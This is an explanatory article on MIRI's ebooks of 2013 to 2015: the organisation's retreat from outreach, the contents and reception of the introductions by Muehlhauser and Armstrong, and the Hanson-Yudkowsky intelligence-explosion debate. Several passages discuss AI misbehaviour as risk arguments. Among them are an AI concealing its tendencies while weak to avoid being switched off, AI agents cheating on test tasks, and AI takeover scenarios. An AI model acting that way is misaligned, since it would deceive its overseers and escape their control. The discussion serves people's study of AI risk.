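# MIRI's popular and collected books, 2013 to 2015

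## Why did MIRI publish four books while cutting back on outreach?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than people. Between April 2013 and March 2015 it published four ebooks. Two are short introductions to the risk, one reprints a long argument about how fast machine intelligence could grow, and one is a very large collection of essays, mostly about how to reason well.

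Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. According to MIRI's history of its own strategy (MIRI, 2024), the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the problem of making such an AI safe. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director when the four books came out. Rob Bensinger, a staff member, edited the last and longest.

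The core worry, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), is that within the next hundred years somebody will build an AI that can manufacture its own robots and push human civilisation aside. The AI could do this without hating anyone, simply by using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

Three ideas recur in the books. One is the *intelligence explosion*, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. Designing an AI takes intelligence, so a machine better at AI design than its makers could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) explained on his blog that in the most radical version, this spiral takes weeks or even hours and ends with an AI able to take over the world.

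MIRI hoped instead for what it called *Friendly AI*, which *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* described as a "stably self-improving AI with humane values" (MIRI, 2013). The AI's self-improvement had to be stable because any rewrite of its own code could damage its goals. Giving it humane values was harder still, because nobody knew how to state them precisely enough to program.

*Inferential distance* is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim you want to make. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of a January 2014 conversation in which Muehlhauser gave an example to Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford. An AI researcher tells Muehlhauser that AI is 300 years away. Muehlhauser asks what the trend looks like per hour of research effort rather than per calendar year, and the researcher has never thought about it. Muehlhauser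 then has to explain that step and several others before he can discuss safety, and the researcher doesn't want to spend the time.

### The four books

- *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, by Muehlhauser, 13 April 2013. This is a short introduction made from essays he had already put online. Muehlhauser (2013) describes it as his attempt to explain why he came to take the intelligence explosion seriously.
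- *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, 4 September 2013. "Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion in which one AI system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. The book runs to 730 pages, most of them blog posts from late 2008. MIRI's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013) also lists the transcript of a 2011 debate in person, a summary and a technical report.
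- *Smarter Than Us*, by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, February 2014. Armstrong (2014) wrote its 51 pages at MIRI's request, which makes it the only one of the four that MIRI commissioned.
- *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, by Yudkowsky, 12 March 2015. The 1,775 pages of Yudkowsky (2015) consist mainly of the Sequences, his linked blog essays of 2006 to 2009 on reasoning, science, values and AI.

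### A retreat from outreach

MIRI (2013) announced the first ebook on its blog on 13 April 2013. In the strategy post, published there the same day, it said it would put less effort into public outreach and move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It also decided not to invest much that year in "expository research", its term for writing that organises and explains what insiders already know, as an introductory book does.

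MIRI gave two reasons for cutting outreach. It doubted that more outreach would add much, though it offered no figures. And two university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, had begun to speak publicly about the same danger with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Mathematics seemed to offer a way around MIRI's lack of prestige, because a mathematician can take an interest in a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. MIRI noted with some pride that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of its drafts within hours.

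By then MIRI had given up most of its public work. Its main outreach event had been the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. Singularity University (2012), a Californian educational organisation, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the conference. Training in reasoning skills went to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Muehlhauser told supporters in that month's newsletter that twelve years of movement-building had ended in "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

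The order of these events makes the two stated reasons a somewhat weaker explanation for the cutback. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, written in January 2014, Muehlhauser explained that MIRI had provisionally decided to reduce outreach in mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the Summit. If the sale had fallen through, MIRI would have kept running the conference. So the cutback began with the offer, and the April 2013 post largely continued a decision MIRI had already made. Still, the reasons were probably sincere. Muehlhauser repeated one of them in October 2013, saying in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* that MIRI had spent most of its history on community-building, rationality training and strategy research, and that other groups were now doing those things.

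### Direct and indirect outreach

Muehlhauser's January 2014 review also changed the policy. He now distinguished two kinds of outreach. *Direct outreach* tells people about the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. *Indirect outreach* spreads other ideas, such as applied rationality or effective altruism (the movement to do good by evidence and calculation), that make MIRI's mission easier to understand without mentioning it. He concluded that indirect outreach worked better and that MIRI should do more of it.

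Muehlhauser argued against direct outreach because a year of small efforts had produced few results. MIRI staff had given talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, to audiences he recalled as between 15 and 40 people. The only benefit he could trace to these talks was contact with people who already knew MIRI. A talk to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit did lead to donations, which he thought was because those listeners were already closer to MIRI's views. Two events in the San Francisco Bay Area drew about 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI, and neither led to a major press story. He judged that networking events where staff talked about superintelligence had produced "negligible value", even after they had tried several ways of presenting the material.

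But when Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as giving money or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact. The most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR), a novel about Harry Potter as a young scientist that Yudkowsky was publishing online chapter by chapter. The Sequences came second. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer whom the December 2012 newsletter thanked for transcribing Summit talks, had come to MIRI through HPMoR.

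In 2013, MIRI had also given schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks of the novel's first 17 chapters. The paperback breaks off in the middle of chapter 17, and the web version of that chapter had unusually heavy traffic. Muehlhauser's best guess was that between 100 and 400 people a month were finishing the paperback and going online to read the rest.

Muehlhauser attributed the pattern to differences between the audiences. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky argued directly for research on controlling superintelligence, which attracted people who liked future technology but who, in Muehlhauser's view, were not especially good at reasoning. The Sequences and the novel attracted people who wanted to reason better. When MIRI later made its case about AI to this second group, more of them acted on it than in the first.

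The tally of first contacts is one director's informal record of his own conversations, with no counts. It covers only people who had already helped MIRI, so it shows where helpers came from but not how likely a reader of the novel was to become one. A novel with a large online readership could top the list even if almost none of its readers helped, while a talk to 40 people could not, however persuasive the speaker. The first contact also may not be what led someone to help. Somebody who arrived through Harry Potter still had to learn about AI risk somewhere, quite possibly from the direct material that Muehlhauser rated lower. The comparison also leaves out cost, which was not trivial, since Yudkowsky stayed on MIRI's salary while he took time off from its other work to write chapters. Muehlhauser called the review personal and qualitative. He said that MIRI was gathering better data, which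 might overturn his conclusions but would more likely adjust them slightly.

Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance and poor communication were perhaps bigger obstacles with researchers than inferential distance. He would have started with badly engineered autonomous systems, which any computer scientist already worries about, and left out self-improving superintelligence. He also thought that Yudkowsky's writing was good at winning people over to a view, but that skeptical, capable researchers don't want that. If he was right, a book of the Sequences would bring in more of the kind of people MIRI already attracted, but few of the academics it lacked.

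In the October 2013 conversation, which MIRI (2014) summarized, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc and now head of the AI company Anthropic, said it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety. MIRI's Yudkowsky replied that it was hard.

### Where the books fitted

MIRI never planned the four books as one program, which helps explain why it published them while cutting back on outreach. Muehlhauser counted *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* and the debate as direct outreach, the kind he was cutting, but their text already existed and the ebooks were inexpensive to produce. He guessed that they had been worth the expense, but admitted that it was too early for specific evidence of good effects.

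*Smarter Than Us* was also direct outreach, and he listed it as an exception to the cuts planned for 2014. By publishing it, MIRI was finishing an old project. Armstrong had written the book in late 2012, before the new strategy, but it waited more than a year because nobody on the staff had time to turn it into an ebook.

Only the Sequences ebook belonged to the new policy. In January 2014 Muehlhauser listed it, along with more HPMoR chapters and more free paperbacks, among the ways MIRI would increase indirect outreach. By June it had the narrower purpose of recruiting. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) he again promised less public outreach, and he listed the book under recruiting because the people who had contributed most to Friendly AI research had read the Sequences and seemed to work better for it. (This has the same weakness as the first-contact tally, since people who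 had not read the Sequences were less likely to have tried Friendly AI research at all.) MIRI meant to release the book in 2014 but missed the date by some months. The delay had one advantage, because HPMoR ended in March 2015 and MIRI could use the ending for publicity. Bensinger (2015) said in *Announcement* that MIRI would like to do so, and one commenter urged him to reach the novel's audience before it dispersed.

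### Books at almost no price

MIRI did not publish these books to make money. Buyers of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* could pay what they wanted for a package of three file formats without copy protection. The book's website suggested $2.99 but let them pay nothing. Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* had the same suggested price and minimum. The debate was free from MIRI and, according to Hanson and Yudkowsky's page for the ebook, available on Amazon for a small fee. *Rationality* was also free from MIRI, or $4.99 on Amazon, of which MIRI kept about $3.50. The debate, *Smarter Than Us* and *Rationality* all carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial use if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms.

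MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports about $7,000 from ebook sales in 2014, against $1,237,557 in contributions. The books also took up little of the director's attention. When readers in the Less Wrong thread *Smarter than us is out* pressed for a paperback, he replied that this was about the 20th most important decision he would make that week, and that he was not sure it was worth two hours of a colleague's time. A print edition appeared later.

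### The year everyone else did the outreach

Public attention to MIRI's concerns rose enormously in 2014, and MIRI gave most of the credit to others, first of all Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI at Oxford. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that year, and Muehlhauser called it the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk took the subject to the press, and CSER and the new Future of Life Institute did substantial outreach. FHI counted more than 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014 and named the book as its highlight of the year. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* records that by July 2015 Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were citing *Superintelligence*. In January 2015, leading AI researchers had met representatives of the safety groups in Puerto Rico. MIRI's representative expected to argue there that superintelligent machines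 pose a serious risk, but found that most of the room quickly agreed there were hard problems ahead.

This fits the April 2013 argument about prestige very well. It fits the January 2014 argument about inferential distance less well, because *Superintelligence* states the danger outright and researchers listened. Muehlhauser had classed Bostrom's book in advance as outreach to researchers because it was a scholarly monograph, and a whole book can cover much more distance than a talk. But MIRI's direct outreach had probably struggled partly because MIRI was an obscure nonprofit without a university behind it. Its help with *Superintelligence* was mostly out of sight. It hosted Bostrom at Berkeley on his book tour, and *MIRI's October Newsletter* (Muehlhauser 2013) had reported that its document production team helped prepare the book for publication.

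## What did the two short introductions argue, and whom did they reach?

*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* began in 2011 as *Facing the Singularity*, a series of web essays that Muehlhauser posted one chapter at a time. ("The Singularity" was a popular name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence.) Readers commented on what is now the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, and he fixed the typos and broken links they found. He was unhappy with his first version of the chapter on the intelligence explosion, so he took it down and rewrote it. One reader thought he was wrong to change the title, because science fiction had used "Singularity" for decades and the word would sell more copies.

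Another reader asked who the site was for and what its purpose was. Muehlhauser said he would try to answer later and that he wished he had more time to test chapters on an audience.

### Twelve chapters before the explosion

The finished *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* has 15 chapters, and the thirteenth is about the explosion itself. In the first chapter, *My Own Story*, Muehlhauser describes losing his Christian faith, starting a popular atheist blog and then, on the website Less Wrong in 2010, finding Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine. He writes that the paragraph "ran me over like a train." He looked for counterarguments for a week, found none that persuaded him, and later quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

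Muehlhauser then raises the suspicion that, having grown up expecting the return of Christ, he may simply have found another world-ending event to believe in. He doesn't think this is quite what happened, but he grants that facts about his psychology are some evidence about how far to trust him. On the discussion page, one reader worried that the chapter would come across as swapping one religion for another. Another thought a link with atheism would do more good than harm, because "it's like a religion" was already the most common complaint about the Singularity.

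Chapters two to five are about reasoning. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, Muehlhauser addresses atheists and skeptics. He tells them that their usual rules (correlation is not causation, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence) are only a start. He calls the next stage technical rationality, which combines logic and probability theory for forming true beliefs, decision theory for choosing actions, and psychological research on how people fall short of both.

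Muehlhauser explains why he put all this in front of a short book on AI in chapter six, *Not Built to Think About AI*. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed sixteen times as many. The only examples of superhuman AI that come to mind are from films, where the humans have a fighting chance because there would be no story otherwise. So Muehlhauser wanted readers to distrust their intuitions before he asked them to consider the argument.

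It's a fair reason, but the lesson also applies to his own forecast. He warns that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening together, and he uses this against optimists, who need several things to go right. But his forecast also requires machines to surpass human ability, improve themselves, gain power over people and have the wrong goals. He answers that disaster could come by many separate routes, which helps only if those routes don't all depend on the same few steps.

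The chapters that follow lead up to the intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains, and in *Plenty of Room Above Us* he lists reasons why machines could exceed the human level. Two of them have aged well. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 75 metres per second, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. An AI could also fill a building, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. He also expected machines to gain an advantage by approximating ideal probabilistic reasoning and by inspecting and editing their own workings. Those two points have not aged well, because today's leading systems are large trained neural networks, and neither the systems nor their developers can easily tell how an answer came about.

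In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser describes a race between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe. He says safety research is losing, wants it to pull ahead, and lists some of the technical problems it would have to solve. One concerns an AI whose goals refer to things in its current picture of the world. If it later adopts a better picture, the old goals may no longer refer to anything, and researchers need to work out what goals the AI would then pursue.

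He adds that readers could help by giving money to groups such as MIRI and by persuading AI researchers, philanthropists and smart young people to take the problem seriously. A commenter on the discussion page found the plan hopeless, arguing that people had failed to deal with the side effects of energy production despite having decades to do so, and that they would have far less time to deal with AI.

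The last chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, is the hopeful one. Muehlhauser imagines a life without pain, ageing or poverty, and calls this a bare minimum for how well things could go, a qualification he added after a reader asked for it.

### The wish and the burning building

The twelfth chapter, *Value is Complex and Fragile*, matters most for the later debate. It uses Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes whatever outcome you request more probable.

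Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building and you ask the device to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear, so you press a button that rolls back time and ask again, this time ruling out an explosion. She falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, you ask for her to be sitting in the chair next to you within ten minutes, unharmed. Thirteen firefighters rush in. One brings her out, and all the others die or suffer crippling injuries.

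Each wish leaves out something you care about, and you notice only when you see the result. Muehlhauser concludes that a wish is safe only if it contains an entire human value system. Nobody has ever written one down, so anyone who built a superhuman AI tomorrow would have to give it an incomplete version.

The reference article *Complexity of value* distinguishes the claim that human values are complex from the claim that a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. Even if a machine could have any goal, giving it the right one might be easy if that goal were short enough to write down. Fragility is the further claim that leaving out one part of human values could make the future nearly worthless instead of slightly worse. In Muehlhauser's example, an AI that had every human value except boredom with repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of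 time.

Yudkowsky said in *Value is Fragile* that its central claim relied on more of his earlier writing than any other statement he had made. That makes the claim hard to explain to a newcomer in one chapter of a 91-page introduction.

### Who read it

MIRI counted 1,379 purchases of the ebook from April to November 2013, or fewer than 200 a month. Some of these may have been free downloads, since buyers could choose to pay nothing. The book's website, where the same text was free to read, had about 2,336 visitors a month, though some may have read only a page or two. The essays were also available as a podcast and, according to Muehlhauser's *About* page, in French and German.

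*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* has 183 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and about two-thirds of them are four or five stars. Reviewers liked it best as an introduction to the subject. One called it his new weapon of choice for convincing people that AI could be the best or worst thing ever. Another was thoroughly convinced that humanity wasn't ready for AI, but disliked Muehlhauser's constant talk of "winning", which made the future sound like a contest that either people or machines must lose.

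Most of the complaints were about depth. One reader estimated that a third of the book was quotation from other articles, and another objected that the main idea got only a chapter or two. A reviewer who worked in software found every point trivial and the writing fit for twelve-year-olds. One reviewer is weak evidence, but he sounds like the kind of technical reader Steinhardt thought MIRI would struggle to win over.

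### Armstrong's shorter case

Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* includes a short story in which a Terminator fights a true AI, rather than a course in rationality. In a passage listed in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he writes that people are primed to fear the Terminator because it resembles the lions, tigers and bears that frightened their ancestors. He argues that they should fear intelligence, which he defines as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

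Armstrong (2014) condensed the argument in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* that August. It starts by comparing people with chimpanzees, whose brains are not much smaller than ours. There are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, while there are billions of people, and other species' survival depends on our decisions. An AI that was pure software could go further than any person by copying itself, training each copy in a different skill and linking the copies into a kind of committee. It might then get rich on the stock market, hack most of the world's computers, or give such good economic advice that governments came to depend on it.

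Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. Armstrong asks readers to imagine a spam filter that becomes extremely intelligent and powerful but keeps its old task of reducing the number of spam messages people receive. It could do this by killing all the spammers, shutting down the internet, or killing everyone, since nobody would then send or receive spam. A person asked to filter out spam would know, without being told, not to kill everyone in the world. The filter has only its instruction, so a programmer would need to code every unspoken limit without error.

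This would mean solving a problem on which philosophers have failed to agree for thousands of years. A mostly correct solution would not be enough. According to MIRI's description of the book, posted with the Less Wrong announcement *Smarter than us is out*, defining one thing wrongly, such as consciousness, might get you roughly 0% of the value you wanted rather than 99%.

Armstrong thinks it wouldn't help if the AI did understand what its makers meant, because its motivation comes from its programming, not from what the programming should have been. The AI would also have a reason to hide its real tendencies while it was weak, since people could still switch it off.

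### "The thing I'd hand to people"

When a reader in the release thread asked what regulars should expect from the book, Armstrong promised only the usual arguments in a concise form. Regulars largely took it that way. One reader who wasn't convinced by all of MIRI's arguments called it the briefest cogent summary he had seen, "the thing I'd hand to people" who asked about MIRI. Another learned only that a book for complete beginners now existed. A third had been saying for years that MIRI needed introductions at several lengths, from 200 words to 200,000, and thought this one was perfect as the short book. MIRI's *About MIRI* page later listed Armstrong's book and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as two of the best nontechnical introductions.

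Someone asked for a paperback because paper looks more credible, which started a longer argument. One commenter objected that paper books have credibility because publishers reject bad ones. He said that self-publishing and hoping readers wouldn't notice was a "dark art", Less Wrong slang for manipulation. Another compared it to wearing a suit to a job interview, which is slightly misleading and which everyone does. One reader, who agreed with his parents that self-published non-fiction was sketchy, said he would wait for Bostrom's hardback from Oxford before recommending anything to "the normals". Muehlhauser had also pointed to the Oxford book when he turned down the request. One listing dates the eventual paperback of Armstrong's book to 1 May 2014.

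The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reviewed *Smarter Than Us* in *H+ Magazine*. The exchange that followed was about method, particularly whether formal analytic philosophy could do much to make AI safe. Goertzel had argued with MIRI about method before. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason, not just about what the evidence showed.

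Replying under Goertzel's review, Armstrong listed four things he expected from philosophy. It should divide the problem into useful parts, such as keeping an AI's goals stable or getting it to model fuzzy human concepts correctly, and solve some of them, ideally in ways that would work for any AI design. It should also make clear which gaps remain and expose the hidden assumptions in other people's proposals, so that researchers could discard the naive proposals and improve the rest. Goertzel added a reply to the end of his review, and Armstrong responded, with a sigh, that he had already dealt with that point several times.

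Armstrong's list is more modest than the book's main argument. If values must be coded completely and without error, solving only some parts of the problem is not enough. But exposing bad assumptions is useful even if nobody finishes the larger job.

### Do language models undercut the argument?

Both authors wrote before large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. If you describe the burning building to a current model, its reply will describe an outcome with twelve dead or maimed firefighters as terrible, and nobody had to program in a rule about firefighters.

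The AI researcher Matthew Barnett built a case on this in his October 2023 essay *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*. He argued that people at MIRI had considered it hard to produce any function that could judge outcomes about as well as a person does. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to him to come close. He concluded that one large part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI should therefore be more optimistic. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 itself had good motives.

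Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said MIRI had always been talking about the difficulty of getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions.

The two introductions partly support both Yudkowsky and Barnett. Armstrong's spam filter understands the order and ignores its spirit, which is clearly Yudkowsky's point. The example dates from 2014, so MIRI's side did not invent the reply after language models appeared. But Armstrong also says that programmers must spell out every implicit limit, and Muehlhauser says "we don't know what wish to make." Barnett is right that developers no longer need to write down a theory of human values before a machine can recognise a bad outcome. Readers today should treat the burning building as a story about motivation.

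This weakens the argument without refuting it. In 2013 the prediction of disaster followed almost automatically from ignorance, because people couldn't give a machine values they couldn't state. It now depends on what motives training actually gives a model, and on how much harm a small error in those motives would do once the model was very powerful.

Tests in which AI agents have cheated on their tasks provide some evidence about motives. Capable models can usually tell what the person setting a task wants, so the cheating fits Yudkowsky's reply better than an explanation based on misunderstanding.

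Good behaviour in such tests is harder to interpret. It would probably not reassure Armstrong, because he expected a weak AI with bad goals to behave well until it was strong. He may be right, but that expectation means a good result can hardly ever count against his view.

### MIRI returns to the public

In its 2024 strategy statement MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, reversing its 2013 choice. It now thought that research on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that ChatGPT had made the public and politicians more willing to listen. MIRI had given up hope that safety research could pull ahead in the race Muehlhauser described, and wanted governments to make an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

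MIRI also began writing introductions again. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) is a blogger's response to a new short introduction that MIRI staff had put online. He called the introduction mostly good and strongly agreed that governments should prepare an off switch, but he was less sure about a long halt.

The larger effort was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. It was what commenters had asked for in 2014, a hardback from a large commercial publisher (Little, Brown, in the United States). It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, far exceeding the earlier figure of 1,379 purchases in eight months. The publisher alone doesn't explain the difference, since by 2025 millions of people were using AI and had their own reasons to wonder about it.

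Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found the argument clear and its conclusion hard to accept. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises that they never fully explained. Her main complaint was that their conclusions had not changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky was imagining hand-written AI programs, even though the new book is about neural networks that learn from human writing. Collier thought that such training might give AI some human values, which is close to Barnett's point.

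MIRI's side answers that the argument never depended on how engineers built the machine. Yudkowsky had thought the problem very hard even for a program whose makers understood every part of it, and nobody understands the parts of a neural network that well.

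## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about, and who has been right so far?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Both expected such machines this century, and both thought the economy would then grow far faster. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and many machines. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a single AI would improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, a scenario known as "foom".

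*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints this exchange along with guest posts by the economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman. Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala for the book's 56-page summary in spring 2012, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's technical report fills roughly the last 150 pages of the book.

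Few beginners would get through the whole book. The two men answer each other's posts from one day to the next, argue about what their words mean, and add comments at the end of chapters. The book suits someone who already takes the intelligence explosion seriously and wants to see an informed critic attack the idea. Everyone else can start with Sotala's summary.

MIRI counted at least 1,240 downloads between September and the end of 2013. The count includes only clicks on links on MIRI's own site, so it misses Amazon, links from other sites and copies that readers passed on.

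### One system or many

Hanson opened the debate by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and stay hidden until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince readers that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

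The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future and seeing modern software would have saved him. Most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

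Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a better mouse didn't improve Engelbart's own brain. People have been improving their tools for thousands of years, but they could never use those tools to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI, he argued, could directly improve the part of itself that does the improving.

Häggström examined this answer in his review of the book, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He supposed that writing takes up 2% of research and development, while the thinking that an AI could take over makes up 90%. A perfect word processor would then speed up research by about 2%. Instant thinking would speed it up tenfold, but the remaining tenth of the work would limit any further gain. The AI might find ways to speed up that tenth too, but Häggström wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had shown why it could.

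Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning one round helps win the next, and it shrinks when competitors can learn from each other and share standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the list, but he expected AIs to be bad at learning from each other. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on LessWrong, quotes his example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it. Their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language." Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in many incompatible versions and later settles on one, after which sharing gets easier.

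### A few insights or a large store of knowledge

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He also thought ideas mattered much more than computing power. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. If so, a small team in a basement might find the missing ideas, and its AI could get much smarter without more hardware.

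Yudkowsky's best evidence was the human species. People outcompete animals that have been accumulating adaptations for millions of years longer, and he attributed this to the design of the human brain, without which an animal can't really compete.

Hanson thought the design of the human brain mattered mainly because it let people accumulate culture. If some people had better brains but were left in a forest, cut off from everyone else, he expected ordinary people to beat them easily by drawing on the rest of civilisation. He thought an AI would likewise need to know a great deal before it could do much.

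For this reason Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his staff typed facts about the world into a huge database. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. He suggested replacing every English word in an AI's database with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess computer would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but he thought the test would show that it contained no knowledge of the real world.

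### Copied brains or designed ones

Hanson thought that whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular human brain as software, was slightly more likely to come first than hand-coded AI. Emulation needs very good scans and a lot of computing power, but its builders can copy a brain without fully understanding how it thinks. Once one copy worked, its owner could make as many skilled workers as there were computers to run them. In a 1998 paper, Hanson calculated that such an economy could double within months.

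Yudkowsky expected designed AI to arrive before brain emulations, though he had no confidence about the decade. He also thought Hanson's calculation left out the most important question, what happens when smarter minds start designing still smarter ones, because nobody in the emulation economy is smarter than the people alive today.

Hanson admitted in 2014 that brain emulation could be an exception to his doubts about sudden leaps. Ordinary software is often worth selling when it's half-finished, but an emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so the first good one might change a lot at once.

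### Economic growth or human evolution

Hanson distrusted forecasts based on ideas that had never predicted anything. People find it very hard to tell a theory that explains the past from one they have unconsciously fitted to it. So he preferred ordinary economics and the long record of growth. He thought growth had been roughly steady apart from three jumps, which came with the modern human brain, farming and industry. He expected machine intelligence to bring another jump, enormous by our standards but shared by a whole economy.

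Häggström, a statistician, thought three jumps were too few to extrapolate from. He also wanted more explanation of why the pattern should continue.

Yudkowsky preferred evolution as a guide. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the report at the end of the book, he argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to improve as it rose. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified" and gave a longer version later in the report.

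Hanson's warning applies to both versions, since nobody had ever used the evolution of apes to predict anything about computers. But economic history also has a weakness, because it covers only periods when human brains stayed much the same, and Yudkowsky expected that to change.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's report reduces the argument to one quantity, *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, which is how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and how much more it can gain by using those gains in the same way. He borrowed the letter k for this quantity from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

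Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it find k further improvements. Counting the first one, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the AI makes 2 improvements in all, and with k = 0.9 it makes 10. With k = 1.1 each round brings 10% more improvements than the last, so the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky describes what the world might look like in three cases:

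- **k below 1, the "fizzle".** Gains shrink quickly because each further step takes exponentially more work. He imagines an AI whose gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would yield a gain of 3, and reinvesting those 3 would raise it to about 3.001.
- **k slightly above 1, the "combustion".** AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up without one system taking over. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.
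- **k well above 1, with quick returns, the "explosion".** This is foom, the outcome Yudkowsky thought likely.

The delay between rounds matters as much as k. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

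An AI improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a late neutron. Rewriting software is much faster, and so is buying or stealing time on existing computers. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore both believe k is above 1 and still expect very different futures. Yudkowsky had no way to measure k and presented it as an open problem, so the report doesn't settle who is right.

### What readers made of it

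Häggström recommended the book "insistently" to anyone with above-average academic ability who cared about humanity's future. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing, and he thought the closing report was well worth reading after the debate. He called Sotala's summary fair but didn't see why it was there. (He had just read the previous 500 pages, so he wasn't the reader who needed it.)

One of Häggström's doubts was about a dialogue in which Yudkowsky imagines observers trying to predict what humans will do without ever having seen intelligence. Yudkowsky uses it to show that unprecedented things do happen, but it reminded Häggström of cranks who say that people laughed at Galileo too.

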